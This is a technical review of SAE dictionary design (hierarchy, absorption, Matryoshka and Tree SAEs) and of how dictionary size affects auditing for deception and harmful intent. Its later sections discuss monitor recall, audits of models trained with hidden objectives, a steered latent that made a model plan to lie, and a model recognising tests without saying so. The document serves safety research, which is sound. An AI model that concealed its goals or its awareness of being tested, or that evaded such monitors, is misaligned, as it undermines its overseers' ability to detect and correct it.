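### Where to cut

Anyone who needs a list of groups still has to cut the tree. Cutting it at a fixed height is the same as stopping single linkage at a fixed distance, so the height determines the number of clusters.

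A common alternative is to keep the clusters that persist over a wide range of heights. HDBSCAN, a widely used clustering program, does this with a tree built much like the robust version of single linkage. As *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) explains, it measures levels by $\lambda$, which is one divided by the distance, and scores each cluster $C$ by its stability:

$$S(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \big(\lambda_{\max}(x) - \lambda_{\min}(C)\big)$$

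Here $\lambda_{\min}(C)$ is the level at which the cluster splits off from its parent, and $\lambda_{\max}(x)$ is the level at which point $x$ leaves the cluster. The program works up from the bottom of the tree and keeps a parent cluster only if its stability is greater than the total stability of the best clusters below it. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) calls this the excess of mass option. This option can cut different branches at different heights, which would suit a dictionary that needs only one broad group for punctuation but finer divisions for mathematics.

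In the houses' single-linkage tree, the group of four exists between $\lambda = 1/39$ and $\lambda = 1/9$, so its stability is $4 \times (1/9 - 1/39)$, or 0.34. The two pairs inside it last until $\lambda = 1$ and have a combined stability of $4 \times (1 - 1/9)$, or 3.56, so the rule keeps the pairs and returns three clusters. If we measured persistence in kilometres instead, the group of four would score $4 \times (39 - 9) = 120$ and the pairs only $4 \times (9 - 1) = 32$, so the rule would return two clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on the scale we choose for measuring persistence.

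HDBSCAN also needs a minimum cluster size. With a minimum of two houses, we get the three pairs, but with a minimum of three, every split produces a group that is too small, so all six houses stay together. The program can also skip the stability comparison and return the smallest clusters that meet the minimum. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), which applies related methods to groups of stars, warns that such clusters are highly sensitive to random variations in density.

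### Concepts with two parents

Cutting a tree well doesn't help if the concepts don't form a tree. "Female scientist" belongs under both "woman" and "scientist", but each branch of a tree has only one parent. For example, we can cluster a female scientist, a male scientist, a female artist and a male artist, giving two people a similarity of 1 if they share a sex or an occupation and 0 otherwise. Two trees tie for the lowest Dasgupta cost, which is 12. One splits the people by occupation first and the other by sex first, so neither has branches for both women and scientists.

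The coloured shapes have the same problem, because a tree of the nine compounds has to divide them by colour or by shape first. Real dictionaries may not form trees either, since Bricken and colleagues saw latents both split and merge as their dictionaries grew.

One solution is to let clusters overlap. Culbertson, Guralnik and Stiller (2016), in *Functorial Hierarchical Clustering with Overlaps*, study maximal linkage, in which the clusters at height $r$ are the largest groups whose members are all within $r$ of one another. Suppose the distance between any two of the four people is 1 if they share an attribute and 2 if they don't. At height 1, single linkage chains all four together, while maximal linkage gives four overlapping pairs: the women, the men, the scientists and the artists. *Consistency constraints for overlapping data clustering* (2016) shows that any method satisfying a version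 of the shrinking axiom gives clusters at least as fine as single linkage's and at least as coarse as maximal linkage's.

The drawback of maximal linkage is that it doesn't simplify the data. Culbertson and colleagues proved that every original distance can be reconstructed from its full hierarchy. A tree is easier to read because it omits some of the relations.

A lattice also allows multiple parents, but with more structure. In formal concept analysis, a concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all those attributes. Any two concepts have a most general concept below them and a most specific concept above them. For example, "female scientist" is the most general concept below "woman" and "scientist", and has both as parents. The lattice for the four people has ten concepts: everyone, the four single attributes, the four combinations,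 and a bottom concept that contains no one because its attributes contradict each other.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, connects this to the idea that models represent features as directions. An object has an attribute if its vector extends far enough in the attribute's direction, and a concept is the region where several such conditions hold at once. Xiong proves that these regions form a lattice, but this is weak evidence about language models because any table of objects and attributes produces one. Testing whether a model's vectors give the right table is more informative. Xiong did this for five groups of WordNet concepts, including animals, food and events, and reports evidence that the vectors encode the lattices and their logical structure.

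A lattice's granularity still depends on the choice of attributes. Twenty attributes can generate up to about a million concepts, and splitting "can fly" into "can glide" and "can hover" would add more. In Xiong's tests, the language model GPT-4o selected the attributes and labeled which objects had them.

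## Dictionaries that learn several levels at once

Building a tree from a finished dictionary doesn't change its latents, so it can't fix any broad latents that absorption has stopped from firing where they should. Several research teams have instead changed the training so that one dictionary keeps both broad and narrow latents.

### A loss for every level

The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a list of sizes $\mathcal{M}$, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on. The encoder runs once, and training then scores the reconstruction from each dictionary separately:

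$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (A further term revives dead latents.) An ordinary SAE is the special case with one size in the list.

Every term of this sum uses the early latents, and the first term uses only them. Using an early latent for a rare word would be wasteful, so the early latents tend to cover common, general features. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token came from the first 2,304.

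The nested loss also penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, "starts with S" occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with "short" in 5%. Suppose the first level has one latent and the second has two. If the parent latent does not fire on "short", the full dictionary can still reconstruct the word exactly, but the first level reconstructs nothing, and its squared error on that word rises from 1 to 2. This adds 0.05 to the average loss, while absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.003 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

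However, the first level is itself a narrow dictionary, so it is open to hedging. With one latent, the lowest error came from tilting the parent's direction 13 degrees toward the child. The second level pulls the latent back, because a tilted latent can't reproduce the parent when it occurs alone. If the second latent supplies whatever is missing on "short", the two levels' errors add up to

$$0.40 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

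which is lowest at a tilt of 7 degrees. So even in this simple case, the nested loss prefers a parent latent that contains about an eighth as much of the child as of the parent. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about a first level with a single latent: it lines up with the parent only under an extra assumption, since the average activation contains some of every child.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial activations made from a tree of features, in which a child feature could occur only when its parent did. An ordinary SAE with one latent per feature showed the usual absorption. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, with small overlaps between some directions. However, it had the correct number of latents, and training steered its L0 to the true value. A researcher would not know either number for a real model.

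They also studied a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still responded to both.

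### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and the five sizes listed above. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The loss in reconstruction is small compared with the large drop in absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its predictions were about as good as with other designs, at least at a higher L0. Training took about 50% longer.

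An L0 of 40 is well below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for this model, and low L0 makes absorption worse, so some of the Matryoshka SAE's advantage might disappear in a less sparse dictionary. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width on the same layer and text collection with an L0 of 100. The BatchTopK SAE's absorption rate was only 0.19, but the Matryoshka SAE's was still much lower, at 0.016.

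The latents were also easier to use. On 35 classification tasks where the classifier could read only one latent, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested. They also did considerably better on two concept-removal tests, one of which tries to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. Matryoshka SAEs seemed to contain fewer compound latents too. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their decoder directions, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size.

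Results were less encouraging for a small model trained on chess games, where researchers know the model should represent the state of the board. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board state about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly less well at high L0. This may be because chess positions have less hierarchy for the nested loss to preserve.

### Comparing designs across widths

Most of these measurements come from SAEBench, a public set of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed for comparing SAEs. It covers reconstruction, absorption, single-latent classification, concept removal and automatic descriptions. In its results, wider SAEs generally reconstruct activations better but often do worse on the tests that resemble practical tasks.

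Bussmann and colleagues ran these tests on dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs did as well or better at larger sizes, while other designs often did worse. This removes much of the penalty for choosing a dictionary that is too large. A researcher could train the largest dictionary the budget allows and still find broad latents at the front.

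However, the comparison averaged over the same three L0 values (40, 80 and 160) at every width, so it can't rule out that ordinary SAEs might perform better if L0 rose with width. As described earlier, Peng and colleagues saw parent latents return in very wide ordinary SAEs that also had a higher L0.

SAEBench's results also give reason for modesty about all the designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* summarises them as showing that simple classifiers trained directly on the activations often match or beat SAE latents when labelled examples are available. Dictionaries are most clearly useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled yet, and having several levels helps with that.

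### Penalties on similar latents

Two other remedies keep an ordinary, unordered dictionary and add a penalty. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalises latents whose decoder directions are similar. The decoder direction of an absorbing latent such as "short" contains part of the "starts with S" direction, so the penalty pushes the two apart.

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, also looks at how strongly the latents respond across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

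$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if that is negative) and $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ over the batch. Take 100 inputs in which the parent occurs alone 20 times and with the child 5 times. Without absorption, the two lists have lengths $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which add up to 7.24. With full absorption they have lengths $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, which add up to 7.63. An L1 penalty ranks the two cases the other way round. The similarity factor strengthens the effect, because the correct latents are perpendicular and pay nothing.

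Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100:

| Design | Absorption rate | Average highest similarity to another latent |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 |

The C²R paper describes C²R as having the best absorption results, but the Matryoshka SAE had a lower absorption rate in this test, in the paper's other Gemma tests, and on Llama 3 8B. C²R did better only on Qwen3 8B, where every design had a rate below 1%. The paper's main argument for C²R is that it preserves the model's output better, but its score was only slightly higher, at 0.963 compared with 0.960 for the Matryoshka SAE.

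The last column is weak evidence for the two penalties, since both reduce similarity directly. Low similarity is also not always desirable. If a model stores related concepts in similar directions, a penalty may distort or merge them, a risk Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Children that need a parent

In a Matryoshka SAE, a latent's position shows roughly how general it is but not which broader latent it belongs to. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds links between parent and child latents into the dictionary. Each latent of a top-level SAE has its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 child latents and works in a space of 4 or 8 dimensions. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and at most one of its children can be active at a time. Such a dictionary can represent a corgi as "dog" plus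 whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

The loss combines the error of the full reconstruction with a tenth of the error from reconstructing with the top level alone. Without the second term, the top-level latents might do little more than activate their child latents.

The researchers trained this design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent latent responded to marriage, and its children responded to divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents. However, both had 32 active latents at the top level and the hierarchical one could add up to 32 children, so the comparison isn't at equal L0.

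Absorption was lower than in the ordinary SAE and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Some remained because the structure only prevents children from absorbing their own parent's cases. If "short" is at the top level, it can still absorb cases from "starts with S".

In another test, Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active latents on the last token of 1,000 English sentences and their translations. A score of 0 means the two sets are identical, and 16 means they don't overlap. For English and French, the average was 8.4 with the hierarchical design and 9.8 with the ordinary one. The hierarchical design also had lower scores for the other five language pairs, which suggests it learns somewhat fewer separate copies of the same concept for different languages.

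### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the dictionary. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the latent just subtracted. This suits a hierarchy in which parents and children have perpendicular directions while siblings, such as two breeds of dog, overlap.

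On artificial trees with this geometry, the MP-SAE preserved the relations within and between levels, while the other designs tested, including Matryoshka, did not. The result is a median over ten runs, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the artificial data had exactly the structure that the MP-SAE was designed for.

The procedure also doesn't favour general latents. For the French question in the earlier toy example, the best match is "question in French", which leaves nothing for "French" or "question" to explain. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, later tested MP-SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The MP-SAEs gave the best reconstruction of the four designs compared, but they had more absorption and splitting than a plain TopK SAE, and their latents were harder to interpret.

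### Pairs that only look related

To find a hierarchy in an unstructured dictionary, researchers usually look for pairs of latents in which one is active almost whenever the other is. Bussmann and colleagues drew their trees with a version of this method. When a latent matched several parents, they kept only the closest one.

Cao and colleagues show that such pairs can be unrelated. One latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of most other latents. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were specialised versions of the same idea, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". This third latent was matched because the time latent was also weakly active on those words.

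They therefore add a second condition, which uses a linear probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child is active. The probe's direction represents the child's concept, and the decoder directions of both the parent and the child must be among the five that match it best. Neither condition is enough alone. For a latent that responds to "Monday", the probe matched a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" better than it matched the time latent.

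Their own design, the Tree SAE, assigns every latent either to a parent in a broader level or to the root. A child can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of successively larger groups of levels. In GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, far more of its pairs met both conditions than pairs from Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or TopK SAEs. It had better reconstruction than Matryoshka SAEs, with similar absorption and splitting.

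This is good evidence that matching activations is an unreliable way to find parents. It is less convincing as a ranking of designs, because Cao and colleagues chose a loss that pushes latents towards meeting their second condition. Some pairs in the Tree SAE still fail that condition, and the rigid structure leaves more latents dead than other designs do. Like any tree, it also can't give a concept two parents.

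### Settings that remain

None of these designs removes the choice of granularity. Each one replaces or supplements the dictionary size with other settings:

| Design | Chosen by the researcher | Variations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Number, sizes and weights of levels | 3, 5 and 10 levels; random sizes; two weightings |
| Muchane and colleagues | Top-level size; children per parent; dimensions per family | Several top-level sizes; 16 and 64 children |
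| Tree SAE | Number and sizes of levels; active latents per level | 2 and 4 levels; three total sizes |
| C²R | Dictionary size; strength of penalty | Five strengths |

Matryoshka SAEs seem to work fairly well with different choices of levels. With three levels, Bussmann and colleagues got better predictions but more absorption than with five. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions and interpretability considerably worse. Drawing the sizes at random for each training step gave similar or slightly worse results. Giving more weight to the full dictionary made the results more like those of an ordinary SAE. They chose five equally weighted levels as a reasonable balance, which still depended on how much they valued each score.

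C²R has a similar adjustable parameter, the strength of its penalty. As Jin and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily from 0.19 to 0.04. They chose 5, the strongest setting that didn't harm reconstruction.

The Tree SAE comes closest to learning its own branching. During training, it regularly moves dead children to parents with a higher loss per child, which is the total loss on the inputs where a parent is active, divided by its number of children. If two parents have losses of 90 and 30 and there are four children to share, the first gets three and the second gets one. Common concepts therefore tend to get more children, whether or not they have more natural subdivisions. The researchers also limit granularity by hand. They don't let a latent be a parent if it is active less than once in 50,000 tokens, because in their experience such rare latents shouldn't be divided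 further.

The number of active latents is easier to choose after training. A trained MP-SAE can take more steps, and each step improves the reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE likewise lets the user choose a level after training, much like cutting a dendrogram. Its smaller levels explained slightly less of the variance than BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at the same size and L0.

### Agreement between runs

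If models have a real hierarchy of concepts, separate runs should find the same broad latents with the same children under them. None of these studies tested this directly. Jin and colleagues found that a design's scores were stable across five runs, but two dictionaries can have the same absorption rate and different latents. There is some reason to expect the broad levels to be consistent, since Peng and colleagues found that small ordinary SAEs were far more consistent between runs than large ones.

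The closest evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from *Attribution-Guided Distillation*, which looked for latents that stay useful when training restarts. After each run on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimated how much each latent in the smallest level affected the model's predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, copied its encoder directions into a new SAE and froze them. They reset everything else to random values.

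After seven rounds, 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. A control suggests that these directions matter. When the researchers froze 197 random directions instead, the new SAE almost stopped using them during training, whereas it kept using the selected ones.

But because the directions were copied, this test is much easier than one where the new dictionary has to find them from scratch. It shows that a new dictionary can use the old latents, but not whether it would have learned them without help. The decoder directions were also reinitialized each time, so even a copied latent could contribute differently to the reconstruction.

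The outcome depended heavily on sparsity. Training collapsed at an L0 target of 640. At 160 or 320, many latents stayed in the selected set from one round to the next, but at 20 to 80 few did, even though each new SAE was given their encoder directions. That range includes the L0 of 40 at which Matryoshka SAEs had their most striking advantage in absorption, so labels for the broad latents of one such dictionary may not fit the next.

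## What dictionary size means for auditing safety-relevant concepts

An auditor who examines a language model for deception wants to know whether the model represents deception at all, and whether some latent fires whenever it does. Answering these questions doesn't require canonical units. But a dictionary can fail on either question because its latents are too broad or too narrow, even if each one is easy to understand.

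Recall and precision measure how well a set of latents detects a concept. The set flags an input when at least one of its latents fires. Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that the set flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept.

### Three ways to miss a concept

A dictionary may have no latent for a safety-relevant concept because the concept is too rare. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept tended to have its own latent only if it occurred at least about once per $N_{\text{live}}$ tokens. An auditor who finds no latent for a rarer concept can't tell whether it is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. The obvious remedy is a larger dictionary.

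A dictionary can also split a concept across many narrow latents. Instead of one latent for deception, it might have separate latents for perjury, forged documents, broken promises and dozens of other forms. An auditor will probably find a few of these and, because they look convincing, have little reason to keep searching.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a bad form of this, which they call incoherent splitting. Two latents divide a concept with no clear boundary between them, for example by responding to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each latent looks fine alone, so checking latents one at a time misses the problem. Their software therefore has researchers compare pairs of similar latents before judging any single one. It then extends a small number of human judgments to the rest of the dictionary, which had 16,384 latents in their case study.

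Finally, the dictionary may have a general latent that fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, for instance because more specific latents have absorbed them. An auditor might then find a latent labelled "deception" that fires only on examples of deception. Those examples don't include the missed cases, so the auditor can't tell from the label that the latent misses any.

A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts but tends to worsen scattering and gaps, at least in SAEs without a safeguard such as the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE. An auditor therefore can't solve all three problems by changing the size alone.

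### The cost of watching many narrow latents

Suppose that a concept occurs in 0.1% of texts and that the dictionary scatters it over 40 latents. Each text with the concept activates exactly one of them. Their shares follow Zipf's law, so the $i$th latent covers a share of

$$\frac{1/i}{1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/40} \approx \frac{0.234}{i}$$

Each latent also fires by mistake on 0.01% of texts without the concept. In a million texts, 1,000 contain the concept, and each latent that the auditor watches adds about 100 false alarms:

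| Latents watched | Real cases caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 234 | 100 | 23% | 70% |
| Largest 10 | 685 | 1,000 | 68% | 41% |
| Largest 20 | 841 | 2,000 | 84% | 30% |
| All 40 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100% | 20% |

The ten largest latents miss almost a third of the cases, and more than half of their alarms are false. Monitoring all 40 latents catches every case, but four in five alarms are false. The smallest latent catches about six texts and adds 100 false alarms.

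A single broad latent with the same error rate would catch all 1,000 cases with 100 false alarms, a precision of 91%. This comparison assumes that each narrow latent produces as many false alarms as the broad one. If splitting instead divided the broad latent's false alarms among the 40 narrow latents, monitoring all 40 would work just as well as monitoring the broad one.

How many latents to watch depends on the cost of each kind of error. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) considers a monitor for a model that drafts customer-service replies, and assumes that a missed error costs \$50 and a false alarm \$0.42. At those prices, watching the ten largest latents in the example would cost about \$16,200 per million texts, nearly all from missed cases, while watching all 40 would cost about \$1,700. If both kinds of error cost the same, it would be best to watch only the two largest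 latents.

### Latents that stay silent

The example assumes that a narrow latent never misses a case within its share, which is optimistic. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents fire on texts similar to those that normally activate them. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. This method doesn't rely on a written description of the latent, which might be wrong.

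One study examined an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts meant to activate them, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves.

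Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with about a million latents compared with 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000. If each latent in the example caught 86% of its own cases, monitoring all 40 would give 86% recall, and monitoring only the ten largest would give 59%.

These averages exclude latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, as well as those that stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one, so the comparison between sizes is less reliable than it looks. It also omits the rare latents that an auditor might need most.

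### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents for many safety-relevant concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, some more specific than others. Their examples from the smallest dictionary, with about a million latents, include secrecy, sycophantic praise and insecure code. Those from the largest, with 34 million, include treacherous turns, biding one's time and biological weapons. We would expect this pattern if more specific concepts need larger dictionaries. But these are selected examples, so they don't prove that the smallest dictionary lacked the more specific concepts.

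They found most of these latents by giving the model a targeted prompt and looking at which latents were most active. They checked that a latent affected the model's output by fixing its value far above the normal range. When they set the latent for insecure code to five times its usual maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When they set the secrecy latent to the same level, the model planned to lie to the user.

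Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these results. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will naturally represent betrayal, and representing lies doesn't mean that the model tells them. They wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They also said granularity could create illusions, because some results might change if a dictionary grouped the fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty differently, but they had seen no evidence of this.

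The main gap in an auditor's evidence is recall. The texts that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to, and steering shows that it can influence the output, but neither shows how many instances of the concept it misses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a latent can even be good for steering and useless for detection.

This can happen when a model stores two features in opposite directions, like the two features that share a single number in Shi and colleagues' example. A latent that points along this line perfectly matches both features if the researcher ignores the sign of the similarity, as is common. But it fires for only one of them, even though pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction produces the other.

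Bal tested this on a toy model that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matching latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. A small test on GPT-2 Small found matching latents for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven had no causal effect. Seven latents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is enough to justify testing each latent before using it.

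Munigety also argues for testing every latent by intervention, based on results from a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Fifteen latents responded strongly to particular names, but with all 15 switched off, the model still gave the right answer on 98% of prompts. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents fired as before, but their effect on the output became much weaker.

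An auditor who only wants an alarm could still use such latents, because they only have to fire reliably, whether or not they play a causal role. To claim that the model relies on a concept when it produces an answer, the auditor also needs the causal evidence.

### Comparisons with linear probes

An auditor who has labelled examples can train a linear probe on the activations instead of using a dictionary. The examples then determine the granularity. If perjury and broken promises are both labelled as deception, training fits a single direction to both.

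In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two approaches detect harmful intent in user prompts. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 for a harder test, which included prompts from other collections and unfamiliar jailbreaks, phrases that users add to get past a model's refusals. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to do well on this test because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

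The linear probe instead outperformed the SAE latents. Its AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the harder test. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the harder test. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

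The dictionary seems to have split harmful intent across several latents and lost part of it. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the harder test than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions lacked some of the relevant information. But this doesn't show that another dictionary size would have worked. As Smith and colleagues point out, "harmful intent" may be a human category that doesn't correspond to any small set of the model's own concepts.

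Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was not a fair test of whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier that uses a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. One reply was that auditors need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. Both points seem right. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the latents match real features, but good evidence about which tool to use when labels are available.

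Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion using 113 classification tasks, including recognising basketball players' names and spotting front-page headlines. They asked whether someone who already has several standard classifiers would benefit from adding one based on SAE latents. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data.

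With plenty of data, this procedure chose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. It also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the SAE classifier when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

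They also compared SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. Width made relatively little difference, while a higher L0 and more latents per classifier both helped. Width probably mattered little because the classifiers could use up to 128 latents and had labels to select them. With labels, an auditor can find and combine many of the latents that a concept is split across. Width should matter more to someone who watches only one latent, as it did in the tests of Leask and colleagues.

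An advantage of a classifier built on latents is that a person can inspect it. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one for living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on texts that differed from the training set. Smith and colleagues discovered from a question-mark latent that all the questions in their training data were harmless. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their data with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, they add that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. The dictionary with the lowest error may therefore not give an auditor the best detector.

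The evidence on deception itself is similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with ordinary activations at one layer of Gemma 2 27B, using several kinds of lies. On most datasets, classifiers based on latents did about as well as those based on activations, or slightly worse. They sometimes did better when the model was under pressure to give harmful answers, but not with every method.

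### Searching for problems nobody has named

A probe doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that results on SAEs look contradictory because they come from two kinds of task. The failures come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting it or steering towards it, and the successes from tasks that look for an unknown one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The paper recommends SAEs for discovering concepts and accepts that other methods may be better for acting on them afterwards.

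When an auditor is looking for unknown concepts, a missing latent is worse than a redundant one, which is a reason to use a large dictionary, or several sizes. Once the auditor has found a concept, they can collect labelled examples and train a probe, and the dictionary size no longer matters. Marks would add an intermediate case, where the concept is known but nobody can collect data that isolates it. For example, an auditor might want to separate what a model believes from what it thinks the user believes.

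Audit exercises test discovery more directly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Techniques based on SAEs initially looked best, but Marks, who worked on the exercise, later reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. This weakens the case for SAEs, though an outside auditor may not have access to that data.

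One model is too few to compare tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could chat with the model in every investigation, and ended each one by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

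With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the model under investigation to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models, but SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

This is the most systematic evidence so far on SAEs in audits. It is discouraging, but the study didn't test the effect of dictionary size. The SAE tool used one published set of SAEs and 50 generic prompts. It listed the 50 most active latents at each token and kept the tokens where these shared a theme. If none of the prompts touched on the hidden behaviour, we would not expect a latent for it to fire at any dictionary size. The agent also often failed to use good evidence, partly because it struggled to distinguish it from noise. A larger dictionary with more narrow latents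 might make that harder.

### Latents in system cards

Developers publish the results of their own audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, had a section on the model's internals that covered changes in its representations during training. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic describes experiments with three methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour: SAE latents; attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

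In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, the auditors trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and estimated which latents mattered most for a given output. The SAE's latents included ones for strategic manipulation, risky code, and guilt over moral wrongdoing.

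When auditors use latents to help explain a behaviour they are already looking at, high recall is less important. If a latent for manipulation is active and affects the output, that is informative even if the latent misses other cases. Inferring from an inactive latent that the model isn't manipulating anyone is much less reliable, because the dictionary may have a second latent for the kind of manipulation at hand.

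Researchers are moving some of this work to other methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research in 2025. Smith and colleagues recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute, and planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason step by step, and the differences between models. They kept SAEs as one tool among several.

Researchers at Anthropic have developed natural language autoencoders. As Munigety explains, one language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model recognised some tests as tests without saying so.

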